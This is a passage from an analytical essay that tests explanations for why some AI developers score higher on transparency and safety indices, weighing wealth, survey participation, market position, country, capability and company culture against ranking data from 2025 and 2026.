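Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several panel members share the institute's concerns, so a panel less worried about catastrophic risk might have described the same changes as realistic. But the changes are in published documents, so there is little dispute that the companies made them.

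Only a fairly transparent company can be accused of weakening a detailed pledge, because it must have published one first. Counting broken promises would make Mistral look more reliable than Anthropic. The episode mainly shows that competition can weaken companies' commitments without stopping them from publishing, and a ranking based on disclosure could miss this.

### Other explanations for the pattern

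Wealth, the obvious alternative explanation, is not enough on its own to produce a good score. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are enormous companies, yet each scored 18% or less in the study of safety frameworks. On the FMTI, the six established technology companies average 41 and the seven start-ups average 40. Wan and colleagues report a wider gap, 46 to 36, but those figures don't match their own totals. Lack of money could still hold back a very small developer.

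Answering questionnaires explains companies' rankings better than market leadership does. In the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, the top five companies were exactly the ones that answered the institute's survey. In July, the probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 126, making it less likely than the result for the three market leaders. Answering helps a company's grade, but companies that expect a good grade may also be more willing to answer.

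All three market leaders are American and all three answered the survey, so it makes sense to compare them with similar companies:

| Companies compared on the July 2026 index | Number | Chance that the three leaders would take the top three places |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 1 in 84 |
| Those that answered the survey | 5 | 1 in 10 |
| American companies | 5 | 1 in 10 |
| American companies that answered | 4 | 1 in 4 |

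In the last row, Meta is the only company left to compare with the leaders, and the striking result nearly disappears. This comparison removes a little too much if leadership itself makes companies more likely to answer surveys, since that would be part of the effect it is meant to measure. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of leadership from that of answering surveys.

A company's country affects its score partly because of the indicators the index uses. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company reports to a G7 scheme, and China isn't in the G7. Another is whether the company signed the European Union's code. To reduce this problem, the institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain. It also suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with their regulators in other ways.

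Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes developers of open models, whose customers can build in their own safeguards. This criticism is fair for at least one indicator, which rewards companies for preventing users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. But releasing open models can't explain Mistral's F on safety frameworks, since a company can publish a framework whether or not it releases weights.

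California's law, with its revenue threshold, can't have created the pattern. The same three companies already led in the December 2025 index, and evidence collection for that index ended on 8 November 2025, before the law took effect.

Capability is harder to rule out as an explanation, since a company could rise on both lists by building a better model, even if no customer cared about transparency. But capability doesn't fully determine transparency, because Meta and xAI published very different safety reports for similar models. A proper test would compare several equally capable developers with different market shares, and there aren't enough of them.

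Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere also complicate the comparison because they declined to take part in the 2025 FMTI. Companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, and those that didn't scored 25. Writing the report explains some of that gap. But the companies that wrote reports also did better on six indicators that require a public release, such as model weights or terms of use, with 4.6 points against 3.5. If the absent companies are as secretive as this suggests, including them would lower the average for large companies.

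### How the four expectations did

If openness wins customers, transparency and market position should rise together. Menlo's figures mostly show this pattern among frontier developers selling to businesses, and Anthropic also fits because it was publishing before it became large. But the correlation disappears or reverses for consumers and in Andreessen Horowitz's figures. IBM scored 95 points for transparency but has no noticeable share of the market Menlo measures. The evidence is consistent with customers rewarding openness a little, but also with their not caring about it at all.

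The view that competition makes companies less open fits the industry as a whole better than it fits individual companies. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that a lack of regulation had let the race override safety precautions, and falling scores and weaker pause commitments partly support this claim. OpenAI and Meta, which were struggling in 2025, lost many more FMTI points than Anthropic or Google. In 2026, however, Google and Meta were both well behind, and both improved. The prediction that companies that keep publishing will lose customers was wrong about Anthropic.

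The FMTI results fit the idea that large companies avoid the bottom but don't try for the top. The AI Safety Index results don't seem to, because the market leaders are at the top and xAI, which is part of a very large company, is near the bottom. But Anthropic ranked first on the index with only a C+, and it had the highest score in the study of frameworks with only 34%. The leaders are ahead of their competitors but still far from full marks, which is about what one would expect if customers punish obvious carelessness and pay nothing extra for excellence.

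Differences in companies' leaders and habits would explain the wide gaps between similar developers, such as the 77 points between IBM and Mistral. Wan and colleagues prefer this explanation, and Meta's improvement after it reorganised its AI work supports it. However, it can fit almost any result, because any unexpected score can be attributed to a company's culture. It also implies that companies would change slowly unless their leadership changed. Yet Meta and OpenAI had the same chief executives in 2023 and 2025, and between those years they fell from the top to the bottom of the six companies included in every FMTI edition.
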